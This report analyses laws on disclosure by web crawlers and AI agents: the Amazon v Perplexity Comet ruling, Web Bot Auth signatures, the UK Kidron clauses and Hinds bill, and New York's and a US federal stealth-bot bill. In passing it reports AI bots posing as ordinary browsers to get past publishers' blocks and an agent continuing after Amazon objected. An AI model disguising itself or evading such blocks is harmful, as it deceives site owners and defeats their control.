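Perplexity has since fought a court case over a different product, a web browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can carry out tasks for the user. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that the assistant seems to request pages from the user's own computer. The newspaper's website therefore receives the reader's home IP address, along with Chrome's name, because Perplexity built Comet on the open-source software behind Chrome. Checks of names and addresses would both point to an ordinary reader, which is partly accurate because the assistant is acting for one.

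Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet's assistant, which could shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" on 9 March 2026 that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, by continuing after Amazon had told it to stop. She ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order while it considered the case and set it aside on 4 August.

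The appeal depended on who had accessed Amazon's computers, because the act applies to a person or company that intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the judges understood the technology. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. They rejected Amazon's claim under a similar Californian law for the same reason.

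They were also uneasy that Amazon's argument could have exposed ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an AI agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had similar worries and had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

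The ruling supports Perplexity's idea that an agent can act for its user, but it does little to defend the conduct that Cloudflare described. The judges relied on the fact that the user's computer, rather than a Perplexity server, contacted Amazon. In Cloudflare's test, a server belonging to Perplexity or a contractor requested the page, and the user's computer did not contact the website. The judges also had to decide only who had accessed Amazon, not whether a bot's operator must identify itself to a website.

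According to McCarthy, the judges were careful to confine the ruling to this law and to the evidence about this assistant on Amazon's website, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. Amazon can still set conditions for its customers in its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the blog's owner, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asked whether this left users exposed to legal claims in Perplexity's place. He also expected courts to look more closely at how much an AI company helps its users' agents, with no clear line at which the company becomes responsible.

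Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported in August that Amazon had asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August decision sent the case back to the lower court, where Amazon can pursue the rest of it. British courts are not bound by these rulings, but Parliament would face the same problem if it passed a disclosure law. An assistant like Comet's requests pages automatically, yet the person running it may be a reader at home who would hardly expect to have to register as a bot operator.

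### Who signs, and who checks

By late 2026 some of the largest AI companies had started to sign their requests, but a newspaper could not yet depend on signatures. Corral and colleagues noted that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was already signing requests in August 2025. On 4 May 2026 Google added instructions for checking its signatures to its guidance for websites. Google explains in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* that it signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, and it advises websites to keep checking addresses and names. A newspaper that rejected every unsigned request in Google-Agent's name would therefore block many genuine ones.

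The standard is also behind schedule. The IETF's working group had planned to send its main specifications for approval in April 2026. The group adopted the current draft only on 1 September, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft is not a formal standard and may change, although software makers have already built working versions.

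Under Web Bot Auth, a bot's operator makes and publishes its own keys, and any website can then check the bot's signatures. Search Engine Journal compared the system to a passport, but no central body issues the identities or checks who the operators are first. Many small publishers will probably leave the signature checks to the company that already filters their traffic, and Google says that major network and bot-detection services can do them.

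A signature identifies a bot to a website, but somebody still has to decide which bots to admit. If most websites leave that decision to a few network companies, those companies become gatekeepers, and a new search engine or a university researcher may have to win the approval of each one. Cloudflare used this kind of power against Perplexity when it gathered the evidence, judged it and removed Perplexity from its verified list, all before Perplexity had published its defence. Even if Cloudflare was right about the disguise, an AI company with less money or a smaller audience might have struggled to get its defence heard.

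The people writing the standard know about the problem. In a June 2026 version, Meunier and Major considered a public list of bots' keys and said the difficulty was who would control entry to it. The September version leaves trust decisions to each website and refers to a separate proposal for a registry. Under its charter, the working group is to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the openness of the web. Operators make their own keys, so no network company can stop a bot from signing, but nothing in the draft prevents a company from blocking the bot.

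Meunier and Major also insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything. Most requests have none, including nearly all those from human readers. An operator that wants to stay hidden can leave its requests unsigned. To catch deceptive bots, newspapers would have to tell unsigned bots from people, a problem the working group has excluded from its scope.

A law could require operators to sign, and Meunier and Major give compliance with transparency rules as one reason for bots to identify themselves. Any unsigned bot would then be breaking the law, but the newspaper would still have to work out which of its apparent readers were bots.

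## The UK bill and the attempt that failed in 2025

In January 2025, almost a year and a half before Hinds presented his bill, the House of Lords voted for a disclosure rule much like his. Baroness Kidron, a filmmaker and independent peer, had proposed it as one of several amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The government then used its majority in the House of Commons to remove all of them.

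That bill was mostly about things other than crawlers. In the Commons debate of 12 February, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Second Reading* (2025), MPs discussed an electronic register of births and deaths and schemes that let bank customers share their data. But because the bill was a government bill, Kidron could make both Houses vote on crawlers by amending it, whereas a private member's bill may never reach a vote in both Houses.

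### What the Kidron clauses would have required

In evidence to a committee of MPs in March 2025, the News Media Association described the new clauses and urged the MPs to keep them. Clause 136 was the closest to the Hinds bill. It would have required crawler operators to disclose who they were and what each crawler was for, give copyright holders a contact for complaints, and name the businesses to which they sold the text they collected.

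The same clause dealt with crawlers that serve two purposes. The association complained that Google used one crawler for both its search results and AI Overviews, the summaries above those results, so a paper like the one with the swimming pool article had to accept both or neither. Clause 136 would have made Google run separate crawlers. It would also have stopped Google from lowering the paper in its search results or removing it for refusing the AI crawler.

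The other clauses went well beyond disclosure by bots. Under clause 135, a company that marketed an AI model in Britain would have had to follow British copyright law wherever it had trained the model, and also when the model used live retrieval. Clause 137 would have made AI companies and crawler operators list the web addresses from which they had copied protected work, and say when they had copied it. A newspaper could then have checked the list for its own articles.

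The association suggested that clause 137 could work like a request for personal data. A newspaper or freelance writer would ask the AI company first and go to a regulator only if the company refused, so even a freelancer could make a request without a lawyer. Under clause 138, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, would have enforced the rules and could have fined companies and ordered them to fix breaches. Copyright holders could also have sued for damages or asked a court to stop the copying. Clause 139 required only a government review of technical tools, such as watermarks, for detecting unauthorised scraping.

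### Why the government removed them

Peers added the clauses on 28 January 2025, by 145 votes to 126. The government was then holding a public consultation on AI and copyright, which ran until 25 February, and ministers said they did not want to prejudge the result.

The government also wanted a different policy. Its consultation favoured letting AI companies copy published work for training unless the owner had opted out. Kidron's clauses kept the existing rule that a company must get permission first, and added ways to enforce it. The government could hardly have accepted them without giving up its own proposal. It was also under pressure to loosen the rules. In the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the technology investor Matt Clifford recommended a British regime for text and data mining "at least as competitive as the EU".

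Ministers also argued that the existing law was unclear, and pointed to court cases in progress. The News Media Association replied that a law does not become unclear whenever somebody breaks it and then fights the case. That is partly fair, but there was a real dispute, at least over whether British law applied to AI training abroad. AI companies denied that it did, which was one reason the association wanted clause 135.

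The association had better arguments against the opt-out itself. A publisher can't opt out of a crawler it has never heard of, so the operator of a new one can collect articles until publishers notice it. An opt-out on a newspaper's own website also doesn't cover copies of its articles on pirate sites or social media. According to the association, more than 40 of the top 100 English-language news websites were not blocking any AI crawlers in February 2024.

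MPs removed the clauses in committee in March. Peers then made a narrower demand, that ministers write regulations requiring AI developers to say which copyright works they had used and how they had got them. Peers voted for this by 272 to 125 on 12 May, but MPs removed it two days later by 297 to 168. The MPs' formal reason was that enforcing the rule would cost public money, and only the Commons can decide on public spending. Peers backed another version by 287 to 118 on 19 May and did not give way until June.

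The Lords can delay a government bill but seldom keep blocking one, and they settled for a concession. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, gave ministers nine months to report on AI and copyright and make recommendations, but it did not require crawler operators to disclose anything.

Kidron soon complained about how ministers were using the time. On 7 July, in a Lords exchange reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 7th July 2025* (2025), she recalled that the government had repeatedly asked Parliament to trust it to look after copyright holders. She asked why it had signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI company that 13 news publishers, including The Guardian, were suing over copyright.

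### The reports of March 2026

The government published its reports on time. According to Out-Law's summary, it proposed no immediate change to copyright law for AI training. It promised to gather more evidence on how copyright law affects AI development, study other countries' rules and monitor the licensing market. It would also support the industry in developing tools and standards, including ones for controlling access to published work. MPs, peers and the industry asked for a timetable for this work, but ministers would not give one.

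Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Lisa Nandy had hinted at this outcome in January, when they told a parliamentary committee that nobody had yet found a "workable" way to make training data transparent and let copyright holders opt out. Nandy's view matters more now that she has taken charge of digital policy.

The Hinds bill would require less than Kidron proposed, because a bot's operator can state its identity and purpose without compiling a list of everything it has copied. Nandy could therefore support the bill without contradicting what she said in January. But the government has promised to support industry-led standards, so it could wait for Web Bot Auth, the signature system that engineers at Google and Cloudflare are drafting, before passing any law on how bots identify themselves.

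### What the Hinds bill would do

Hinds, who sits on the Commons committee for culture, media and sport, presented his bill in mid-June 2026, probably on the 17th. The Alton Herald, a newspaper in his Hampshire constituency, reported that several MPs from other parties supported the bill.

The News Media Association, which is helping him draft the new bill, had campaigned for the whole set of Kidron clauses. The bill kept roughly the first part of clause 136. According to a press release quoted in Wiggin's *Automated Bots*, it would not change copyright law or determine how bots may use data. This avoids the dispute that defeated the earlier attempt, because Parliament can require a bot to give its name without deciding whether AI companies must pay for articles. The bill could also attract support from online shops and museums, which get unwanted bots too.

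Hinds said the bill would do "one simple thing", meaning disclosure. The official long title, which sets the limits of what a bill can contain, is more complicated. In UK Parliament's record, it includes "registration of operators of specified automated online software" and duties on those operators "with regard to the functions of that software". Those functions include accessing material that other people have published online.

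Campaigners have seldom mentioned registration. A bot can state its name each time it requests a page without a register, which would need an organisation to run it, rules on who must join and a way to deal with false entries. The word "specified" implies that the bill, or a minister acting under it, would limit the rules to certain kinds of software. The phrase about functions covers more than accessing other people's material, so the bill could in principle regulate how bots behave as well as what they disclose. However, MPs often choose a broad title to leave themselves room, so it would be a mistake to read this one as a plan.

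Parliament had not published the bill's text when Hinds presented it. This is normal, as an MP needs only a title at that stage and can supply the text shortly before the second reading. UK Parliament's record in August still had no summary of the contents. Tobitt's description in October added that operators would have to give contact details, but otherwise the public accounts have stayed close to the association's first statement. They leave most of the difficult questions open:

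- Which bots would the law cover? The association's statement, as published by InPublishing, refers to bots that "systematically access and copy content". That clearly includes a training crawler. It may not include a chatbot that fetches the swimming pool article once because a user asked about the pool, or an assistant working inside a reader's own browser.
- What would the register contain? If it listed only companies' names, the newspaper could not match an entry to a request arriving at its server. It would need something it could check, such as the bot's IP addresses or the public key for its signatures.
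- Who would enforce the law? Kidron's clauses named the Information Commissioner's Office. Ofcom, which regulates online safety, is another candidate, and either would need money and technical staff.
- What would happen to an operator that lied? The public descriptions mention no fine or criminal offence, and no right for a newspaper to sue.
- Who would be exempt? Journalists sometimes use bots themselves, for instance to collect prices or public records for an investigation. A newspaper that had to announce its purpose to the company it was investigating might regret having supported the bill.

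The phrase "UK websites" will also need a definition. The Sun and The Guardian have large audiences abroad, and a British publisher may keep its pages on servers in several countries. A rule based on where the publisher is established would be easier to apply than one based on server location, because the publisher may not know which server answered a request.

A register could help with one problem the association raised in 2025. If operators had to register a new crawler before sending it out, newspapers could learn about it in advance and block it on the first day, though nobody has said the register would work this way.

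### How a private member's bill passes or dies

The Commons usually debates private members' bills on thirteen Fridays in a session, from 9.30am to 2.30pm. Most MPs spend Fridays in their constituencies. Early in each session, a ballot selects twenty MPs who can each bring in a bill with priority on those days. The Hinds bill is one of these ballot bills. According to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks legislation, ballot bills are often the only private members' bills with a chance to progress.

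The first bill on a Friday's list can get most of the five hours. Its opponents may try to keep talking until 2.30pm, because a bill that MPs are still debating when time runs out loses its place. The sponsor can ask for a vote to end the debate, but at least 100 MPs must vote in favour, so the sponsor has to persuade many MPs to stay in London on a Friday.

Bills lower down the list usually get no debate. At 2.30pm a clerk reads out their titles, and any MP can stop a bill by shouting "Object". Parallel Parliament's *Friday 16th May 2025* (2025) records four examples. MPs objected to a bill on dog attacks, whose second reading moved to 11 July, and to one on bailiffs, whose second reading moved to 13 June. Nobody objected to the bills on secure academies and remote court hearings, so both passed their second reading without debate and went to a committee.

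A bill with the same title as the bailiffs bill appeared in the next session. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it ninth of the 22 bills for second reading on 13 November 2026. Thirteen of the 22 belonged to one MP, the Conservative member for Christchurch.

Second reading is the hardest stage for private members' bills because there is so little time, according to Parallel Parliament's *Commons PMBs currently before Parliament*, which counted 185 of them in their initial stages in the summer of 2025. By contrast, every government bill since 1986 has passed its second reading. Even bills that get enough time can fail. *Assisted dying bill defeated in House of Commons* (Bone, 2026) reported that MPs debated and voted down a bill to legalise assisted dying in September 2026, three months after its sponsor introduced it.

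A bill that survives still has to go through a committee, two more Commons stages and the House of Lords. Ministers can help at each point by asking their own MPs to turn up and vote, providing extra time or lending the sponsor the government's legal drafters. They can also kill the bill by having one MP call out "object" on a Friday afternoon. This is why the newspapers wrote to Burnham in October instead of relying on MPs' sympathy.

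### What happened on 16 October

UK Parliament's *Private Members' Bills* gave 9.30am as the start of the day's business. Tobitt's article was published at about 2pm, with half an hour of the sitting left, and still described the second reading as due. It is unclear whether MPs reached the bill that day, and no new date for it has been found.

The bill was not on the list for 13 November. MPs may have approved it in October, in which case it would have moved on to a committee and no longer needed a second reading. If somebody had objected, Hinds may have picked a different Friday. He may also have let the bill drop. The government had still not taken a public position on it.

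The bill may matter even if it goes no further, because it could help shape other legislation, as Tobitt suggested in June. Kidron's amendments failed in 2025, but she had attached them to a bill the government badly wanted, so ministers had to answer them repeatedly and concede something. A peer could try the same tactic by proposing Hinds's wording as an amendment to the next government bill that deals with data or the internet.

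### What existing law already covers

British law already applies to some scraping. Copying a whole newspaper article without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies, and the exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. A newspaper that can prove a company copied its articles in Britain to train a commercial model therefore has a strong case.

It is much harder to sue over copying done abroad. Getty Images v Stability AI concerned photographs used to train an image generator. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store the photographs. Kidron's clause 135 was aimed at this gap, which the Hinds bill would leave open.

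Copyright also protects a journalist's wording, but not the facts. If a chatbot reads the newspaper's article and tells a user in its own words that the pool will close in March, the newspaper may struggle to show that the answer infringes its copyright, though the software may have copied the page to read it. Cerys Wyn Davies, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Out-Law that knowing the extent of unauthorised scraping would help everybody analyse the problem. But she thought Britain and other countries could deal with its effects only by clarifying copyright law and supporting workable licensing arrangements.

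The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to access a computer when you know you have no authority to, and a separate crime to impair a computer's operation on purpose or recklessly. A newspaper that puts an article on the open web has, in effect, invited anybody to read it, so an ordinary visit by a bot is unlikely to be a crime. But the invitation has limits. In 2006 the High Court considered the case of a teenager who had sent a former employer about five million emails. It held that a company with an email system consents to receive ordinary messages, but not a flood intended to disrupt it.

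By the same reasoning, a newspaper might argue that blocking a bot withdrew its invitation, and that a company which returned under a browser's name must have known this. The argument would be strongest where the bot had got past a login or a paywall. Even if it succeeded, the newspaper couldn't claim damages under the Act, which creates only crimes, and would normally have to persuade the police to investigate. Amazon was able to sue Perplexity under the American hacking law because that law allows private claims.

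Contract law gives a publisher more control. Tobitt reported that some publishers had begun putting "search-only contracts" in their websites' terms and conditions, in place of the notices in robots.txt, so that they could bill for each article scraped without a long copyright case. For this to work, the publisher would have to know whom to bill, and a court would have to find that the bot's operator had accepted the terms. It is easier to argue that a company accepted them if it read them and kept scraping than if its software never opened the page where they appear.

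Under all of these laws, the publisher can do little until it finds out who ran the bot. At present it may have to prove illegal copying to get that information, but it needs the information to prove the copying. A duty to disclose would help because concealment would itself be unlawful. The publisher or a regulator could act against a bot that gave a false name without first establishing whether the company behind it had infringed copyright.

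### The problem of hidden and foreign operators

Gill Dennis, also at Pinsent Masons, doubted that this would be enough. She told Out-Law that the effect of any British measure would "ultimately turn on enforcement", and that identifying a bot's true operator and pursuing it in another country would remain complex and expensive. She feared that without better technical standards and international cooperation, publishers could bear the burden while dishonest operators stayed "difficult to police in practice".

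The bill's duties are for bot operators, but the burden of spotting bots that broke the law would fall on publishers, because the evidence would be in their own records. A large publisher already pays a company to study its traffic, but a local paper would have to start doing so.

Suppose an unregistered company in another country rents a server, gives its bot the name of a phone browser and copies ten years of articles from a British newspaper. The company sells the articles to a broker, who sells them to an AI company with an office in London. The newspaper notices the traffic and traces the IP address to the firm that owns the server.

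If that firm is in England, the newspaper can ask a court to order it to name its customer. English courts can already make this kind of order, called a Norwich Pharmacal order after a 1973 case, against a third party that has become mixed up in someone else's wrongdoing. The newspaper must first show that there was probably a wrong. A disclosure law could make that easier, because the bot's false name would be evidence of wrongdoing. New York's legislature has passed a bill with a similar power to identify bot operators. If the server is abroad, the newspaper may have to apply to a foreign court, and that country may have no law against a bot calling itself a browser.

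The name may belong to a shell company. A British regulator could fine that company but would struggle to collect from a business with no property in Britain. By then the bot could be running from another server under another name.

Supporters have only partly answered this. The press release quoted by Wiggin said that the bill was mainly for operators who do not already identify their bots. That is a good reply to anyone who fears the bill would burden honest companies, but a weak one to Dennis, who expects the operators who now hide to be hard to catch. Theo Bamber, the association's chief executive, called the bill "a basic online standard", which suggests a more modest hope that most companies will follow a clear rule once there is one.

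That argument has some merit, because some of those who hide a bot's identity are established companies with customers, investors and lawyers in Britain, rather than criminals abroad. xAI, whose software gave a browser's name in tests this autumn, and Perplexity would both find it difficult to ignore a British law that clearly banned this. Such companies now have little to lose by using an anonymous browser or hiring a contractor that does. A legal duty with a serious penalty would give them more to lose, provided that it also covered bots run on their behalf. Otherwise a company could register its own crawler and hire contractors to run disguised ones.

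In 2025 the association told MPs that AI developers would not have enough incentive to obey the law without robust enforcement. It wanted both a regulator with the power to fine and a right for publishers to sue. Hinds and his supporters have said nothing comparable in public about the new bill. If the bill contains no real penalty, the association's earlier evidence would be one of the best arguments against it.

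The Kidron clauses would also have dealt better with foreign scrapers. The British authorities might never find the company that rented the server, but they could find the AI company in London that bought the articles. Clause 137 would have made that company list the web addresses its training text came from, and the newspaper could then have asked how its archive ended up in that text. Clause 135 would have applied British copyright law to the model if the company sold it in Britain, even if everyone earlier in the supply chain was abroad. Hinds's supporters have left both duties out, presumably to give the bill a better chance of passing. A buyer that ran no bots could therefore comply with the new law and still use articles that a disguised bot had taken.

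## New York's Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act

New York's legislature passed a bill against deceptive bots on 5 June 2026, about two weeks before Hinds presented his in London. Governor Kathy Hochul does not appear to have signed or vetoed it by early December, so it is not in force. Bloomberg Government's headline, *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites*, was therefore premature. It also used "ban" for a duty to disclose, as Press Gazette's headline did in October.

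The text specifies several details that public descriptions of the Hinds bill do not, including who would enforce the law and what would happen to an operator that lied.

### Who and what the bill covers

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026) protects "covered news sources". A newspaper, magazine, broadcaster or digital publication has to meet four conditions:

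- It informs the public in a way comparable to traditional journalism.
- It spends substantial labour, skill and money on original content.
- It publishes or updates at least monthly and has a process for correcting errors.
- It has at least 1,000 monthly readers, viewers, listeners or subscribers in New York.

The New York State Senate published the original version in April. It used the term "covered news site" and mentioned only print and digital publications. Martinez, Eissa and Brandenburg (2026) point out in *Web Scraping Digest* that the publisher need not be based in New York. The Guardian and The Sun would almost certainly qualify.

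New York's bill defines a crawler as any software that accesses a website, much as the bill before Congress defines a bot. The software does not have to work automatically, and the definition's examples include "client" and "user agent", terms that engineers also use for ordinary browsers. Read literally, it makes anyone using a browser the operator of a crawler. Operators can be individuals or businesses, with no exemption for charities or universities. The bill may no longer cover government bodies, because the April version applied to any "person", which included them, while the amended version applies to an "operator", a term whose definition does not mention them.

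A crawler is a "stealth crawler" if it visits a covered news source without having disclosed its identity and purpose. Its user-agent string must give the software's name and version and the company behind it. The crawler must also disclose "all uses and purposes" the content could serve, in a format the publisher can access. If a crawler collected the swimming pool article for both a search index and a training collection, the newspaper would have to be able to find out about both. But a contractor might comply by naming itself and its own software, without naming the AI company that hired it.

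The operator of a stealth crawler would break the law only by using it in a manner that "would damage, impair or burden" the news source's operation, or otherwise cause economic harm. "Burden" could be easy to prove, since every request uses some of a server's capacity, and the bill does not define economic harm. A disguised crawler that copied a whole archive overnight would probably meet the test. A chatbot that fetched the pool article once under a browser's name would use a tiny amount of the paper's computing power and perhaps deprive it of one page view, and it is hard to say how a court would rule on that.

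The enforcement clause adds that the court needs no proof that anyone has been injured. This can still be consistent with the harm requirement if the state must show that the operator used the crawler in a way likely to burden the paper or cost it money, but need not prove an actual loss.

### How a local paper would use it

Suppose the bill is in force and a weekly paper near Albany notices that its website is slow ten nights in a row. The server log shows requests for all 5,000 articles in its archive, from software that identifies itself as a phone browser.

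1. The paper saves the log and looks up the IP addresses, which belong to an internet provider in Manhattan.
2. It asks the clerk of the state supreme court, which in New York is a trial court, for a subpoena ordering the provider to identify its customer. The clerk must issue one within a reasonable time. The paper does not have to start a lawsuit first, and the bill sets no standard of evidence.
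3. The provider must hand over what it has that identifies the customer and preserve any relevant evidence. It names a data company in Texas.
4. The paper writes to the company, demanding that it stop or pay for a licence. Martinez and colleagues note that the bill does not appear to restrict what a publisher does with the name.
5. If the company refuses, the paper takes its evidence to the state attorney general, who alone can sue under the bill. The attorney general can ask a court to order the company to stop, including temporarily while the case continues, and to impose penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation.

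Under the amended bill, the paper could not seek the injunction itself or receive damages. The April version would have let it sue for an injunction, its legal fees, and the greater of its actual loss or $10,000 per violation. That minimum would have helped a small paper that could not prove how much a copied archive had cost it. To recover damages, the paper would now have to sue under another law, such as copyright, and an American publisher generally has to register its articles before it can sue for infringement.

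The possible penalty is also hard to predict, because the bill does not define what counts as one violation. If the ten nights of scraping counted as one continuing violation, the maximum would be $150,000. If each of the 5,000 articles counted separately, the maximum would be $75 million for a single day. A court would be unlikely to accept the second figure, but the bill does not rule it out.

The paper could fail well before it reached court, because a New York subpoena, like an English court's order, would have no direct force abroad. Even a provider in another American state could insist on a subpoena from a court there.

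The provider might also argue that the subpoena power did not cover it. The bill defines a service provider as a company that carries data between points its users choose, without changing the data. The wording closely follows a definition in US copyright law, but New York did not copy that law's second, wider definition, which covers companies that store material for customers. A firm that rents out servers could say it fell outside the bill's definition, though the paper could answer that the firm also supplied the bot's internet connection.

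Even a provider that cooperated might not be able to identify the scraper. It has to identify the customer only "to the extent such information is available", so a customer who opened the account under a false name could stay hidden. Some scrapers also send their requests through home internet connections, so the paper might get the name of a householder who knew nothing about the scraping.

Finally, the attorney general might decide that a weekly paper's complaint was not worth a lawsuit. The paper would then know who had copied its archive but could not use this law to stop them.

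### Two votes and a long wait

State Senator Michael Gianaris introduced the bill on 16 April, and Assemblymember Steven Otis sponsored it in the Assembly. The Senate passed it by 60 votes to 1 on 2 June. FastDemocracy's *S 9934* (2026) records its delivery to the Assembly the same day. It was the last bill the Assembly passed on 5 June, at the end of the annual session.

New York's governor often acts on bills months after they pass, calling them up in batches. The law firm Clark Hill predicted in *New York Ends Legislative Session Focused on Surveillance Pricing and Website Crawlers* (2026) that Governor Hochul would wait until after the November election, which she won. The crawler bill was still awaiting her signature on 13 October, according to Martinez and colleagues. On 9 November, Lewis was still asking in *Here’s where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (2026) how she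 would act on important bills before the end of the year.

Hochul then signed 40 bills and vetoed 21, Clark (2026) reported in *Full list* on 23 November. It is unclear whether the crawler bill was among them. Lawmakers had agreed to change at least five of the signed bills next year in return for her approval. Clark Hill expected the same for the crawler bill, so the version that takes effect may differ from the one that passed.

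The bill would take effect 90 days after becoming law, which would be 31 March 2027 if Hochul signed it on 31 December. Clark Hill gave a delay of 180 days, which does not match the bill's text.

One of Hochul's November vetoes is a bad sign for the bill's supporters. She rejected a requirement for AI systems to warn users that their answers might be inaccurate, calling it an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" that might be unconstitutional. The legislature had passed that bill almost unanimously too, and technology trade groups had lobbied against it, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Part of her concern was artistic and expressive content, which matters less for a rule about what software tells a website. But her one-size-fits-all objection could also apply to the crawler bill, which requires the same disclosures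 from very different kinds of software.

Nobody appears to have challenged the crawler bill in court, and a challenge would be premature until it became law. In June, a trade association's case against another New York disclosure law, which covers prices set by algorithms, was pending in a federal appeals court. A ruling on when the state can make companies disclose information might help decide whether the crawler bill would survive a challenge.

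### The case for the bill and the objections

Publishers defended the bill mainly by citing the cost of bot traffic and the need for openness. According to *First in the Nation Legislation*, a statement from the American publishers' trade body, News/Media Alliance, millions of bot requests a day often overwhelm local papers and broadcasters. Tim Kennedy, president of the publisher of The Post-Standard in Syracuse, told the newspaper group CNHI that New York was asking for "a basic level of transparency" about whom a bot worked for and what it would do with the content.

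NetChoice (2026), a trade association for technology companies, wrote to the Assembly's leaders the day before the vote. It objected that the bill would cover search engines, price comparison tools, security scanners and software that generates link previews, none of which need involve AI training. The bill would cover these tools, but honest search operators already identify their crawlers and could publish a short description of each crawler's purposes. The harm requirement would also protect many tools that make only occasional requests.

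NetChoice had a stronger objection to the clause on "all uses and purposes". An operator can say what it plans to do with an article, but it cannot list everything the article could be used for, especially if it sells text to others. PPC Land (2026), which covers the advertising trade, also expected disputes over this clause. Martinez and colleagues doubted that so much detail would fit in a user-agent string. The bill seems to let operators state their purposes elsewhere, so a link to a web page might be enough. Lawmakers could resolve NetChoice's objection by replacing "could be used for" with the uses the operator intends or permits.

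NetChoice also complained that a company could break the law without knowing it had visited a covered news source, and the bill indeed does not require knowledge or intent. Another complaint was that the bill did not say who was responsible when an AI agent acted for a customer. NetChoice's warning about speculative claims by plaintiffs was less convincing, because the amended bill lets only the attorney general sue.

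That warning makes more sense for the subpoena. In New York, obtaining information before a lawsuit normally takes a court order, and judges expect evidence of a good claim. Under the bill, a publisher could request a subpoena from the clerk based on an allegation. In August the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined 18 civil society organisations in urging Hochul to veto the bill, arguing in part that publishers could unmask people without showing misconduct or injury.

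Martinez and colleagues saw some judicial oversight in the process, and a provider could ask a judge to cancel a subpoena. But the bill does not require anyone to tell the customer, who may have the strongest reason to object. If the publisher's software mistook a reader for a bot, the reader could lose their anonymity before anyone checked. A better bill would make the publisher show a judge its logs and give the customer time to respond.

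EFF was right that unmasking crawlers would not by itself relieve overloaded servers. But the groups' letter went too far in saying the bill would in effect criminalise automated access to the open web, because the bill creates civil penalties and no criminal offence.

### A state law for worldwide bots

A bot's operator cannot tell from outside whether a news site has 1,000 readers in New York, so the safest course would be to identify the bot on every site. The state would then in effect set a rule for much of the internet. That would suit publishers elsewhere, including in Britain, but the US Constitution limits how far a state can burden trade beyond its borders.

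This would not necessarily defeat the bill. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in very small pens, although most of the farms affected were in other states. But California was regulating meat sold in California, while New York's bill does not require any part of the scraping to happen in New York. As written, the bill could apply to a bot in Singapore that copied The Guardian's articles from a server in London, because enough New Yorkers read the paper. New York courts presume that state laws do not cover conduct entirely outside the state, so they would probably look for a closer connection to New York.

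Like a British regulator, the attorney general would also struggle to reach anonymous scrapers abroad. Congress could remove the state's power altogether. PPC Land noted that the White House had asked Congress in March to override state AI laws, though the proposal did not specifically address crawling.

### Why only news?

Diane Kennedy, president of the New York News Publishers Association, told CNHI that the bill would help protect the organisations that provide the labour, skill and capital for original journalism. That is a reason to help newspapers, but bots cause the same problems for other websites. They slowed down the server of the Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, which the bill would probably not protect because it publishes water data instead of news.

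Because of this limit, courts may also have to decide what counts as journalism. The bill would not cover a local blogger who broke important stories but had no process for correcting errors, though it might cover a celebrity gossip site that had one. A government that protects only some publishers on such grounds invites a free-speech challenge.

There is still a reasonable case for starting with news, because a narrow law leaves more software unregulated, including some that EFF wanted to protect. EFF's examples included journalists who used disguised crawlers to investigate how Amazon ranked products. New York's bill would not affect those visits because Amazon's shop is not a news source. But a researcher who used the same method to study newspapers would have to disclose the crawler or risk a penalty if it burdened their sites.

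## The US federal bill and the objections to it

On 23 July 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act (H.R. 9915), a bill against deceptive bots. It would protect every website, while New York's bill would protect only news sources. The sponsors are Laurel Lee and Gus Bilirakis, both Florida Republicans, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission* named the News/Media Alliance, the American publishers' trade body, as the bill's author.

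### What the House bill would prohibit

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026) contains two prohibitions:

- **The burden rule.** Nobody may use a "stealth bot" to access a website in a way "reasonably likely to damage, impair, or burden" that site or another internet service, either technically or commercially.
- **The disguise rule.** Nobody may intentionally hide the nature of a bot so that it appears to be a human user, for use in connection with generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code and the like.

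As Brown pointed out, the disguise rule doesn't require harm. An operator could break it with a single harmless request. But the rule covers only bots that pose as people. A training crawler that falsely identified itself as Googlebot would not be posing as a person, so only the burden rule would apply to it.

The bill defines a bot as broadly as New York defines a crawler, and its examples include AI agents. A stealth bot is one that has not disclosed its identity and purpose. To avoid the label, a bot must have an accurate user-agent string and, when it requests a page, disclose "any proposed use" of the content in a format the website's operator can access. The bill's examples of uses include search indexing, training and retrieval augmented generation, a common technique behind live retrieval.

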